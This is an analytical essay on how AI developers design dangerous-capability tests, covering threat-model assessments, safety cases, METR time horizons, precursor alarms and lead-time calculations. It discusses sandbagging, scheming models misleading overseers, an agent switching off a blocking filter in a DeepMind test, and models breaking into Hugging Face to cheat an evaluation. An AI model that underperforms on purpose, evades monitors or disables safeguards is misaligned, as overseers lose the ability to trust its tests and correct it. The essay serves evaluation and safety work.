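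A relative assessment takes days, since it consists mostly of automated benchmarks. If a new model does worse than last year's at hacking, coding and general reasoning, and last year's model was safe without safeguards, the developer can reasonably stop there. If last year's model was safe only because of its filters, the new one needs equivalent filters. A model with lower scores can also have a new kind of ability that the benchmarks miss. For example, a model that has learned to interpret video of laboratory work might need further testing even if its general scores are unremarkable.

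A bottleneck assessment can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. If a model gets past the known bottlenecks, its developer may add safeguards right away or run a threat simulation to measure how much the model actually helps an attacker. Because simulations are expensive, the Forum suggests running some of them periodically to measure the risk from AI models in general, instead of once per release. Developers can also use the results to correct the cheaper tests. For example, if volunteers with a model complete the simulated attack only when that model scores above 70% on a bottleneck test, the developer has some basis for a 70% cut-off.

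Simulations can make an attack look easier than it is, because the organisers tell participants what to aim for and may give them a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. A small simulation can also easily miss a real benefit from using the model. If 10% of people succeed unaided and 30% succeed with the model, two groups of ten would average one and three successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

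Developers don't have to use the three types in this order. The Forum says that different types may run in parallel, and that the line between a bottleneck assessment and a simulation isn't always precise.

### Biology tests for a coding model

RepliBench (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also splits its pathway, autonomous replication, into component abilities. Meta's report on Code World Model, an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters, ties its biology tests to two outcomes named in the company's safety framework. In CB1, people with low or moderate skill obtain medium-impact chemical or biological weapons. In CB2, highly skilled people obtain high-impact biological weapons.

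For one of the tests, outside experts started with the broad phases of an attack (acquisition, production and later processing) and identified the kinds of laboratory work involved. They replaced the dangerous organisms with similar but less harmful ones, then wrote 300 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge and troubleshooting that the work requires. A high score does not by itself show that a model could help someone at a laboratory bench.

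Meta found that Code World Model generally performed at or below the level of three open-weight models from 2025, and concluded that publishing its weights was unlikely to add to the risk of either outcome. This is a relative assessment, although the tests came from a threat model. The results look less reassuring when compared with those of human experts, who scored 22% on a virology troubleshooting test. Code World Model scored 24%, and the best of the other models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 41%. On two other biology tests, Code World Model came within half a point of the experts.

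These scores would be a reason to investigate further in a bottleneck assessment that used expert performance as its cut-off, but they are reassuring in Meta's comparison because anyone can already download a better model. Like any comparison with an open-weight baseline, Meta's shows only what the release adds, and the scores suggest that novices may already have some expert-level help.

Meta is open about much of what it didn't cover. It says its biology tests address knowledge and experimental design, but not every ability that could matter in practice. It also didn't retrain the model to remove its safety training, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is more plausible for the people in CB1 than for those in CB2, who could probably find someone to do it. In cyber security, one of the framework's outcomes is an automated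 break-in to a well-protected corporate network. Meta tested the model on separate challenges with two basic tools, and lists the lack of a realistic corporate network among its limitations. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about that outcome.

### The inability argument, link by link

A developer that uses low scores to justify a release needs to explain why they mean low risk. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for the claim that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The template does not assess a real model, and it dates from a time when developers relied largely on such inability arguments.

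The template first divides cyber attacks into conventional and novel ones. Developers may not be able to foresee novel attacks well enough to test for them, so Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and an emergency plan to take the model offline. The plan doesn't work for models whose weights have been published. They also concede that a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

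For conventional attacks, the argument goes from risk models to proxy tasks, then to evaluation settings and results. A risk model specifies an actor, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Developers have to test at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated abilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that an AI model that can't help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern under the others. This reasoning is doubtful because AI models have uneven abilities. A model that makes frequent mistakes might be useless to a novice but valuable to an expert who can spot them.

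The proxy tasks are two sets of hacking challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The system passes as safe if it can't raise the non-expert to the next tier, "cybersecurity apprentice". This conclusion holds only if failure on the challenges implies failure against real infrastructure. If attackers can use a flaw that someone else has already published, for example, a model's failure to discover new ones proves little. The tiers also miss some kinds of uplift. A non-expert who carries out ten times as many attacks at the same skill level stays in the same tier, and Goemans and colleagues list this as a problem for future work.

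Evaluators then choose whether to let the model work alone, give it occasional hints or have people use it. They may need more than one of these settings, because someone with technical skill could build an automated agent that achieves more than the same person would by chatting with the model. Finally, the score has to reflect what the model can do. It may be too low because evaluators made too little effort or because the model deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues suggest further training on successful examples as a safeguard against both. However, a state might have better examples than the evaluators do, such as a private collection of vulnerabilities.

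The argument needs all of these links to hold, so small doubts add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took a seven-component fragment of a safety case based on the template and calculated that 95% confidence in the whole requires 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole would be only 70%. These figures assume that the components are independent and all necessary, and separate lines of evidence for the same claim could raise confidence. Even so, it is hard to be 99.3% sure of some claims, such as the one Barrett and colleagues considered that the company would take the model offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false.

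Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely eight of the template's known weaknesses were to be real problems. They put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and sandbagging that survives further training at 19%. But all 50 "experts" behind the estimates were instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so their agreement is weak evidence. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the safety case to reduce or remove most of these weaknesses.

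### What later reviews found

Google DeepMind later published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer doesn't intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both awareness of its own situation and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It used proxy tasks to argue that the model didn't have both.

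*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes that severe harm requires so much stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Neither case involved stealth, though both were accidents, so nobody had anything to hide. Knight Capital's loss also falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion minimum for severe harm. But CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, which shows that a single change can pass ordinary checks and still do severe damage. If some routes to harm don't require the ability that the evaluators tested, a low score on it provides no evidence about those routes.

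The reviewers also found that DeepMind's case never defined "severe harm" and didn't specify whether the "AI model" included tools and long-term memory. Without those details, an outsider can't work out which tasks would have been adequate. The reviewers add that some of these abilities make a product more useful, so the developer is trying to improve them. They therefore want a safety case to specify what observation would invalidate it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise calls for attention to a system's capabilities throughout its life.

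Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that AI tools can now produce documents that look coherent even if nobody at the company understands the argument. They propose that whoever approves a release should have to show that they can explain the safety case, challenge it and predict what would follow if part of it changed. They devised tests for this but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

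For the most capable models, developers may no longer be able to make an inability argument. OpenAI lost that option in cyber security for Astra when it announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. A developer then has to argue that its safeguards will prevent the harm or that the model will reliably behave well. The developer still needs tests derived from a threat model, because they show which steps the model can help with and therefore what the safeguards have to block.

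## Testing capabilities that serve many threat models at once

To spread through a company's network, the ransom group's model has to plan a long series of actions and recover when one fails. An AI system that copies itself from server to server would need the same ability, and so would a model that sabotages its own developer. A developer can test enabling capabilities like this one centrally instead of building a new test for every pathway.

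### Which threat models need which abilities

The table rates seven enabling capabilities in five threat models. "Needed" means the AI system would pose little danger in that threat model without the capability. "Helps" means the capability makes the harm easier or larger, but people could supply it or the actor could manage without it. The ratings are illustrative, and a designer would have to justify each one.

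| Ability | Ransom group | Novice making a biological weapon | People running a mass manipulation campaign | Model scheming against its developer | AI system spreading copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long autonomous work | Helps | Little effect | Helps | Helps | Needed |
| Tool use | Helps | Helps | Helps | Needed | Needed |
| Planning and recovery from error | Needed | Needed | Helps | Needed | Needed |
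| Awareness of its own situation | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Needed | Needed |
| Stealth | Helps | Little effect | Helps | Needed (disputed) | Helps |
| Persuasion | Helps | Little effect | Needed | Helps | Helps |
| AI research | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Helps | Helps |

Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using and watching it, matters mostly when the AI system is the actor, since the four criminals already know their own situation. Stealth matters in most columns, but the ability differs between them. For the ransom group it means not setting off a company's alarms, and for a scheming model it means misleading the people who check its work, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

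Google DeepMind organised some of its early tests by ability. *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk from the time of the Gemini 1.5 models, describes tests of a model's ability to hack, persuade, self-proliferate, do machine-learning work and reason about itself. In the persuasion tests, a model talked to volunteers and tried to win their trust, keep up a lie or get them to act against their own interests. The company had seven threat models at the time, and the speaker admitted that their link to the tests was "very rough". A matrix like the one above at least shows where the link is missing.

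### Whether to test them centrally

Central tests take less work, because a separate test for every "needed" or "helps" in the table would mean 26 tests instead of seven. Central tests can also give earlier warning, since a model may become good at long autonomous work before anyone has used it to complete a whole attack. And they may reveal a danger that no designer listed. For example, an assessor who had never imagined models breaking into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation could still have measured how well those models carried out long, multi-step attacks.

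The drawback is that a general score is a poor measure of ability at any particular bottleneck. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents (models that act through software tools) completed the company's own research tasks unaided. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The average of the three rates is 46%. A designer who relied on that average would overestimate the danger if their bottleneck resembled the coding task and underestimate it if their bottleneck resembled monitoring.

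Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of the index. So a high general score is a good reason to run the specific tests, but it shouldn't be used in their place.

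### METR's time horizon as a measure of autonomy

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the source of the best-known measure of long autonomous work, observes that agents often know how to do each step of a task but struggle to string the steps together. Even rare errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time will complete 100 actions without a mistake in only 37% of attempts. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, it will succeed in 61%.

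METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their times to measure how hard each task is. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the human task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. In simplified form, the curve is

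P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and *b* = 1, the agent would succeed at 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would therefore be 30 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can run. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. An agent's chance of success can also differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the attacker in a threat model can try again, simply repeating the attempt would therefore help mainly with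 the tasks that had mixed results.

In May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Only 31 of these tasks took people eight hours or more, up from 14 before an expansion that METR (2026) announced in January. Once a model solves nearly all of the 31, few failures remain from which to estimate its limit. If all 31 took exactly eight hours and *b* were 1, a model that solved 28 of them would have a horizon of 8 × 28/3, or about 75 hours, while one that solved 26 would have a horizon of 8 × 26/5, or about 42 hours. Two tasks would then change the estimate by about 33 hours, and either of them could be faulty.

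The choice of statistical method also matters more near the top of the range. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. An 80% horizon is shorter than a 50% horizon, so it stays within the range of the tasks for longer as models improve. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's critique of forecasts based on such measures, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours.

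Horizons below 16 hours are also uncertain, because the human times used to calculate them are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere from about four to 23 hours. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version. The measure is therefore more reliable for tracking growth than for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold, such as ten hours.

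Equal multiples of task length also differ in how much difficulty they add for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from two to 30 minutes. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is thus much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

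METR published newer results in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Performance kept growing exponentially on tasks that a computer can check, but models did worse on those that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

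Agents handle much shorter tasks in everyday work than on benchmarks. Naam estimates that they reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and broken tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing contractors who are new to each task. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster.

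The right time horizon for a designer to use depends on the harmful step. Many steps in a cyber attack probably resemble METR's checkable tasks, because an intruder finds out immediately whether, for example, a password works. In a biological attack or a manipulation campaign, feedback is slower and harder to interpret, so the shorter horizons measured on real work may be a better guide.

### Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness

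Google DeepMind's inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relies on two of these abilities, situational awareness and stealth. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind cited expert opinion that a scheming model would need at least basic situational awareness. For stealth, it reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so an AI system under similar oversight would need at least that much skill.

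DeepMind's stealth tasks tested whether a model could act covertly, and its awareness tasks whether a model understood its own circumstances well enough to remove a restriction on itself. In one of the company's earlier tests, for example, an agent had to write a message that a filter kept blocking, so to succeed it had to realise that the filter existed and switch it off.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show either ability on these tasks. The reviewers considered this moderate evidence that the model lacked the specific skills tested, but only weak evidence that it lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use. The result doesn't apply to later models. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which suggests that situational awareness, at least, has been improving.

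DeepMind's argument holds if the model lacks either stealth or awareness, so testing for both adds a safety margin, but the margin is smaller if one cause can make both conclusions wrong. If each conclusion had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 4%. A model that deliberately failed the tests would make both wrong at once. If half of each 20% came from this shared cause, the chance that both were wrong would be about 11%. A model would need some awareness and some stealth to fail on purpose without getting caught, so the tests are least reliable for models that have the abilities being tested.

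### AI research as an ability that raises the others

Skill at AI research has little direct effect on three of the five threat models in the table, but a system that has it can help its developer build a successor that is better at everything else. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining this effect. According to the main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI.

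Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam also points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If METR's estimate is right, though, progress that used to take a year now takes a little over six months, and reassuring results in the other domains go out of date that much sooner.

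### Why several passes may amount to one

Shared abilities make scores in different domains move together. Between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two or three months apart, scores rose by about 20% on most of DeepMind's dangerous capability tests and by about 10% on some of the persuasion measures. A few weeks of better elicitation then added roughly another 30%. Across the models that METR has measured, Naam reports, five extra points on the Epoch index went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. (This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two scores that rise over time will be correlated. It would be more convincing if models released at the same time ranked in the same order on both.)

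Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is capable of dangerous long autonomous work. It runs four tests, in cyber attack, biology, persuasion and AI research, all of which require that ability. An incapable model fails every test, and a capable one has a 30% chance of failing each because of poor elicitation. After one failed test, the probability that the model is capable drops to 23% (0.15 ÷ 0.65). After four failures, it drops below 1% if elicitation problems occur independently in each test. But if all four tests use the same agent software, and the 30% is the chance that this software makes a capable model fail all of them, the probability stays at 23% because the last three tests add no information.

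A new model can also cross several danger thresholds at once. If the next model has an independent 10% chance of crossing the threshold in each of five domains, there is a 41% chance that it crosses at least one and almost no chance that it crosses all five. If a single shared ability decides all five, the chance of any crossing is only 10%, but the model would then cross all five together. The developer would get fewer warnings and have less opportunity to learn from a first, isolated one. It would also need safeguards against five kinds of harm at the same time, possibly with only enough staff and computing power to handle one.

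Developers can make their evidence more independent by having different teams test the same ability with different software and kinds of task, and by including some tests that don't depend on long autonomous work. For a biological threat model, they could ask volunteers to complete a harmless laboratory procedure with the AI model's advice. Poor agent software could not cause this test to miss a dangerous ability, because the volunteers would do the work themselves.

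## Designing precursor tasks that give early warning

A developer that tests only for a dangerous ability learns about it too late to prepare, because a model that passes the test is already dangerous. Designers therefore add precursor tasks, which test for something a model must be able to do before it can do the dangerous thing. When a model succeeds at one, the developer treats the result as a warning and uses the remaining time to prepare safeguards.

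In the ransom example, suppose the developer is most worried about a model that can take over a whole company network by itself, a task that would take a skilled person 40 hours. The precursor task could be taking over a smaller network, which would take the same person five hours. A model that succeeds at the precursor task can't yet do all of the criminals' work for them, but one of its successors probably could.

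### What has to be true for the alarm to work

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, examined what developers take for granted when they rely on such alarms. The approach works only if:

- the dangerous ability requires the precursor, so that no model can have the first without the second
- the precursor comes earlier, which may not happen if both abilities depend on the same underlying skill and appear together
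- the gap is long enough, and the tests frequent enough, for someone to notice the precursor in time

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded that developers couldn't rigorously justify these assumptions, since nobody could reliably predict the order in which abilities appear or how far apart they are. Some orderings are easier to predict than others. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a back door in complicated code. But developers may train only a few generations of models before they reach a dangerous one, so they would have little chance to test their forecasts.

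Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to halt development if a developer couldn't justify its assumptions. They still thought the tests were worth running, though not as evidence of safety. That seems right, because an alarm that works four times out of five is very useful for deciding when to start building safeguards, but the absence of an alarm is weak support for an inability argument.

A model can also skip a precursor because of a detail the designer overlooked. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an example from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the AI Security Institute (AISI) built. A misconfigured router let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected machines without first taking over outward-facing ones. If AISI had set an alarm for a model taking over an outward-facing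 machine, a model could have seized the research division's whole network without triggering it.

### Building an easier task

The usual way to make a precursor is to start from the dangerous task and remove some of the difficulty.

| Change | In the ransom example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Make the task easier | A network of five machines instead of 50 | The small network may need different skills |
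| Count partial milestones | The number of steps completed before the model gets stuck | One hard step may be the only real obstacle |
| Give hints | Tell the model which machine has a weakness | Finding the weakness may be the hard part |
| Let an expert do single steps | A tester takes over where the model fails | The result depends on the tester |
| Lower the pass mark | One success in 20 runs instead of ten | The one success may be luck |

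AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes an easy and a hard version of a biological design task. In the easy version, evaluators give the model the reference numbers of the database entries it needs. In the hard version, the model has to work out what it needs and how to find it. By late 2025, models could find the entries even from general instructions but still struggled to complete a design, so success on both versions came before the full ability.

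AISI also uses milestones. It built The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and records how many steps each model completes.

In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a Google DeepMind researcher described a way to measure how much help a model needs to finish a task. A person can choose the best of several options that the model suggests, or evaluators can calculate how likely the model was to take each action in a human's solution. Both methods measure help in bits of information. Choosing among eight suggestions supplies up to three bits, because 2³ = 8, and an action to which the model gave a probability of 1 in 32 counts as five bits. Suppose three successive models need 60, 40 and 20 bits of help to finish a task. A developer might then expect the next generation to succeed unaided, while a pass-or-fail test would have shown only three failures. The researcher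 said in 2024 that very little work existed on predicting when a model would pass a test it currently fails.

### Google DeepMind's early warning evaluations

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path if nobody adds safeguards. The company sets an "alert threshold" below this level to flag models that might reach it before the next full assessment. It calls the gap between the two a safety buffer, and may test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up.

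Between full assessments, the company runs lighter checks on new versions of a model after further training. These checks matter because a model can improve a lot without getting a new name. AISI received a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, which in three of ten attempts completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and writes a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may just be to update the threshold. In April 2026 the company also added "tracked" levels for harms that are significant but less than severe. These levels partly serve as another warning, although each has its own safeguards.

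The framework's description of this process doesn't say how many months the buffer should last, so outsiders can't check whether it is long enough.

### Calculating the lead time

A designer can estimate the lead time from how fast models' time horizons grow. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, then

lead time = doubling time × log₂(dangerous task length ÷ precursor task length)

The 40-hour network takes eight times as long as the five-hour one, so the horizon has to double three times. METR's estimates of the doubling time have ranged from 89 days, for the period since 2024, to about seven months, for 2019–2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts METR's recent trend at about four months. The alarm would therefore give 21 months' warning if the horizon doubles every seven months, 12 months' if it doubles every four months, and about nine months' if it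 doubles every 89 days.

The formula can also be used to find how long the precursor task should be for a given warning time. Suppose safeguards take five months to build and the developer tests every three months. In the worst case, a model becomes able to do the precursor task just after a test, so this has to happen eight months before it can do the dangerous task. With a four-month doubling time, eight months is two doublings, so the precursor should take a person a quarter as long as the dangerous task, or ten hours. With an 89-day doubling time, it should take about six hours.

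A small test budget can greatly shorten the warning a precursor task gives. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research measured a cyber horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex with a budget of two million tokens (small units of text), and 10.5 hours with ten million. That difference is about 1.8 doublings. At Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months per doubling, testers using the smaller budget would detect a precursor about ten months after attackers with the larger budget could use it.

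Task length is also only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for AI, as Fithian's reanalysis showed for short tasks. For a two-minute precursor to a 30-minute task, the formula gives nearly 16 months of warning at a four-month doubling time. But the two tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so the same model might learn to do both.

### How much warning past precursors gave

AISI's forecasts show how quickly the warning from a precursor task can shrink. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling at least every eight months, so a precursor an eighth as long as the dangerous task would have given at most two years' warning. By February 2026 AISI had reduced its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which cuts the warning to 14 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted,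 and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The tests had also become too easy. Only six of the tasks took people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited tokens to keep scores low enough to compare. A series of precursors needs tasks well beyond what current models can do, or the designer can't tell how much of the gap is left.

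The order of difficulty has been more reliable. The AI Security Institute found that models in late 2023 completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which require less than a year of experience, and that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Apprentice-level success therefore gave more than a year's warning of the first expert-level success. Progress was fast after that, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks.

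Zero Energy gave much less notice. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Lowering the pass mark would have given no earlier warning, because the success rate went from zero to 100% in one step. The easier network did give some. No publicly released model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes, and GPT-6 Astra came out about five months later. (Zero Energy had no security staff to respond to an attack, so a defended company may still be some way off.)

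Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump on tests against real software and hardware. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 15% to 30% on medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on both, so the easy challenges would have been poor precursor tasks for that model.

AISI's record on autonomous replication covers more than two years and uses 11 of the 20 tests in RepliBench, AISI's set of component tasks. The best model of early 2023 scored under 5%, and by summer 2025 two models scored over 60%. Models did best at getting money and computing power, which come early in the pathway, and worse at copying themselves to new machines and staying there, roughly as a designer would expect. But the tasks are simplified, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The scores are also percentages,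 not task lengths, so they can't be used in the lead-time formula. A rise from 5% to 60% is a useful warning only if someone has decided beforehand which score calls for action.

Of OpenAI's two cyber levels, High can serve as the precursor and Critical as the dangerous capability, though High is serious in its own right. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. About seven months later, in September, it unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model at Critical, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi. The real gap may be even shorter, because the High rating was a precaution and the ability itself may have arrived later.

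### False alarms

An easier precursor task gives an earlier alarm, but more of its alarms will be false. Suppose the alarm goes off if a model succeeds at least once in 20 runs. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would have an 88% chance of triggering it, but a model that succeeds only 1% of the time would still have an 18% chance. If each alarm meant a pause in development, staff would soon find reasons to ignore the alarms.

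Developers can save money by using precursor tasks to decide which models need better tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, starts with low-cost tests and sets "pre-hazard thresholds" below the hazardous levels. A developer can then run its expensive tests only on models that have crossed the lower threshold.

Google DeepMind's option of updating the threshold is also reasonable after a false alarm, but it shortens the lead time. If the task length models can handle doubles every four months, moving the alarm from five-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks removes four months of warning. The developer should record the reason for the change, and someone outside the team waiting to release should approve it.

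An alarm can be correct even if no harm follows, because safeguards may have prevented the harm. A better test is whether later models acquired the dangerous ability, and how soon.

### Warnings that come before the safeguards are ready

Google DeepMind's 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* said that if a model set off an alarm before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. The 2026 framework lets the company choose specific safeguards when a model reaches the critical level, because it can't always foresee what will suit models beyond the current frontier. For misuse, it requires adequate deployment safeguards before external release, but not before internal use or further development. Security for the model's weights is a separate requirement. Leaving the details until later is sensible for filters,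 which a developer can adjust fairly quickly. It is riskier for work that takes longer than the buffer between the alarm and the critical level, such as rebuilding the systems that protect the weights.

When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, it also paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet its strengthened security requirements. About six months after the first High rating, some of OpenAI's work still lacked the controls Astra required. OpenAI had started preparing earlier in biology, where it described its preparations in June 2025 while its models were still approaching High.

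Safeguards can improve considerably in a few months. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to get past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and over seven hours for another system that came out six months later. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Monitoring and account bans would have to stop most people who try repeatedly.

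Defenders elsewhere also need the warning, because a closed model that reaches a dangerous level is a precursor of open-weight models that will have the same ability without enforceable safeguards. AISI calls the time between the two an "adaptation buffer", during which institutions can strengthen their defences. KBY Technologies reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said open models would probably reach a similar cyber capability during 2027. KBY Technologies cites a lag of four to six months, which is too short for a company that needs a year to replace an outdated system.

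## Combining step results into a judgement about the whole pathway

A developer that has tested each step of a pathway has a score for each one, but its release decision depends on whether an actor can complete the whole pathway. Multiplying the numbers for each step was correct in the earlier ransom calculations because each invented number was the chance of success at a step given that the previous steps had succeeded. Real test scores rarely measure this, because evaluators usually test each step separately, from a clean starting point they have prepared, and so don't learn how one step affects the next.

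### What ten good scores imply

Suppose a pathway has ten necessary steps, and a model succeeds at each one in 90% of tests. If the steps are independent, the model completes the pathway in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). If nobody knows how the steps depend on each other, the chance of completing it could be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

If each step of a ten-step attack works at nine companies out of ten, the whole attack could work at anywhere from none to nine of them. It works at nine if one company blocks every step and the others block nothing. If each company instead blocks one step, and each blocks a different one, the attack fails everywhere. Real companies are probably closer to the first case, since one that neglects its software updates is likely to neglect its backups too.

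An attack can't succeed more often than its least successful step, however the steps depend on each other. A low score on one step can therefore support an inability argument, provided the actor needs the model for that step and the test allowed as many tries as the actor would have.

If each try has a 90% chance of success and every step allows three independent tries, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.1³) and the whole ten-step pathway succeeds 99% of the time, compared with 35% when each step allows only one try. The estimate for the pathway therefore depends on whether failed steps can be retried, as well as on the ten scores.

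| Assumption | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| One try per step | 35% |
| Three tries per step, and the attacker notices every failure | 99% |
| Three tries, but half of all failures go unnoticed and ruin the attack | 58% |
| Three tries, but each failure has a 30% chance of alerting someone who ends the attack | 72% |
| One try, and each of the nine hand-overs between steps works 95% of the time | 22% |
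| One try, but a person rescues half of the failed steps | 60% |

A second try helps only if the attacker knows that the first one failed. The ransom group's model might wrongly identify an old copy as the company's backups, and the group would discover the mistake only after the company had restored its data. A failure that defenders notice can also end the attack while the model still has tries left.

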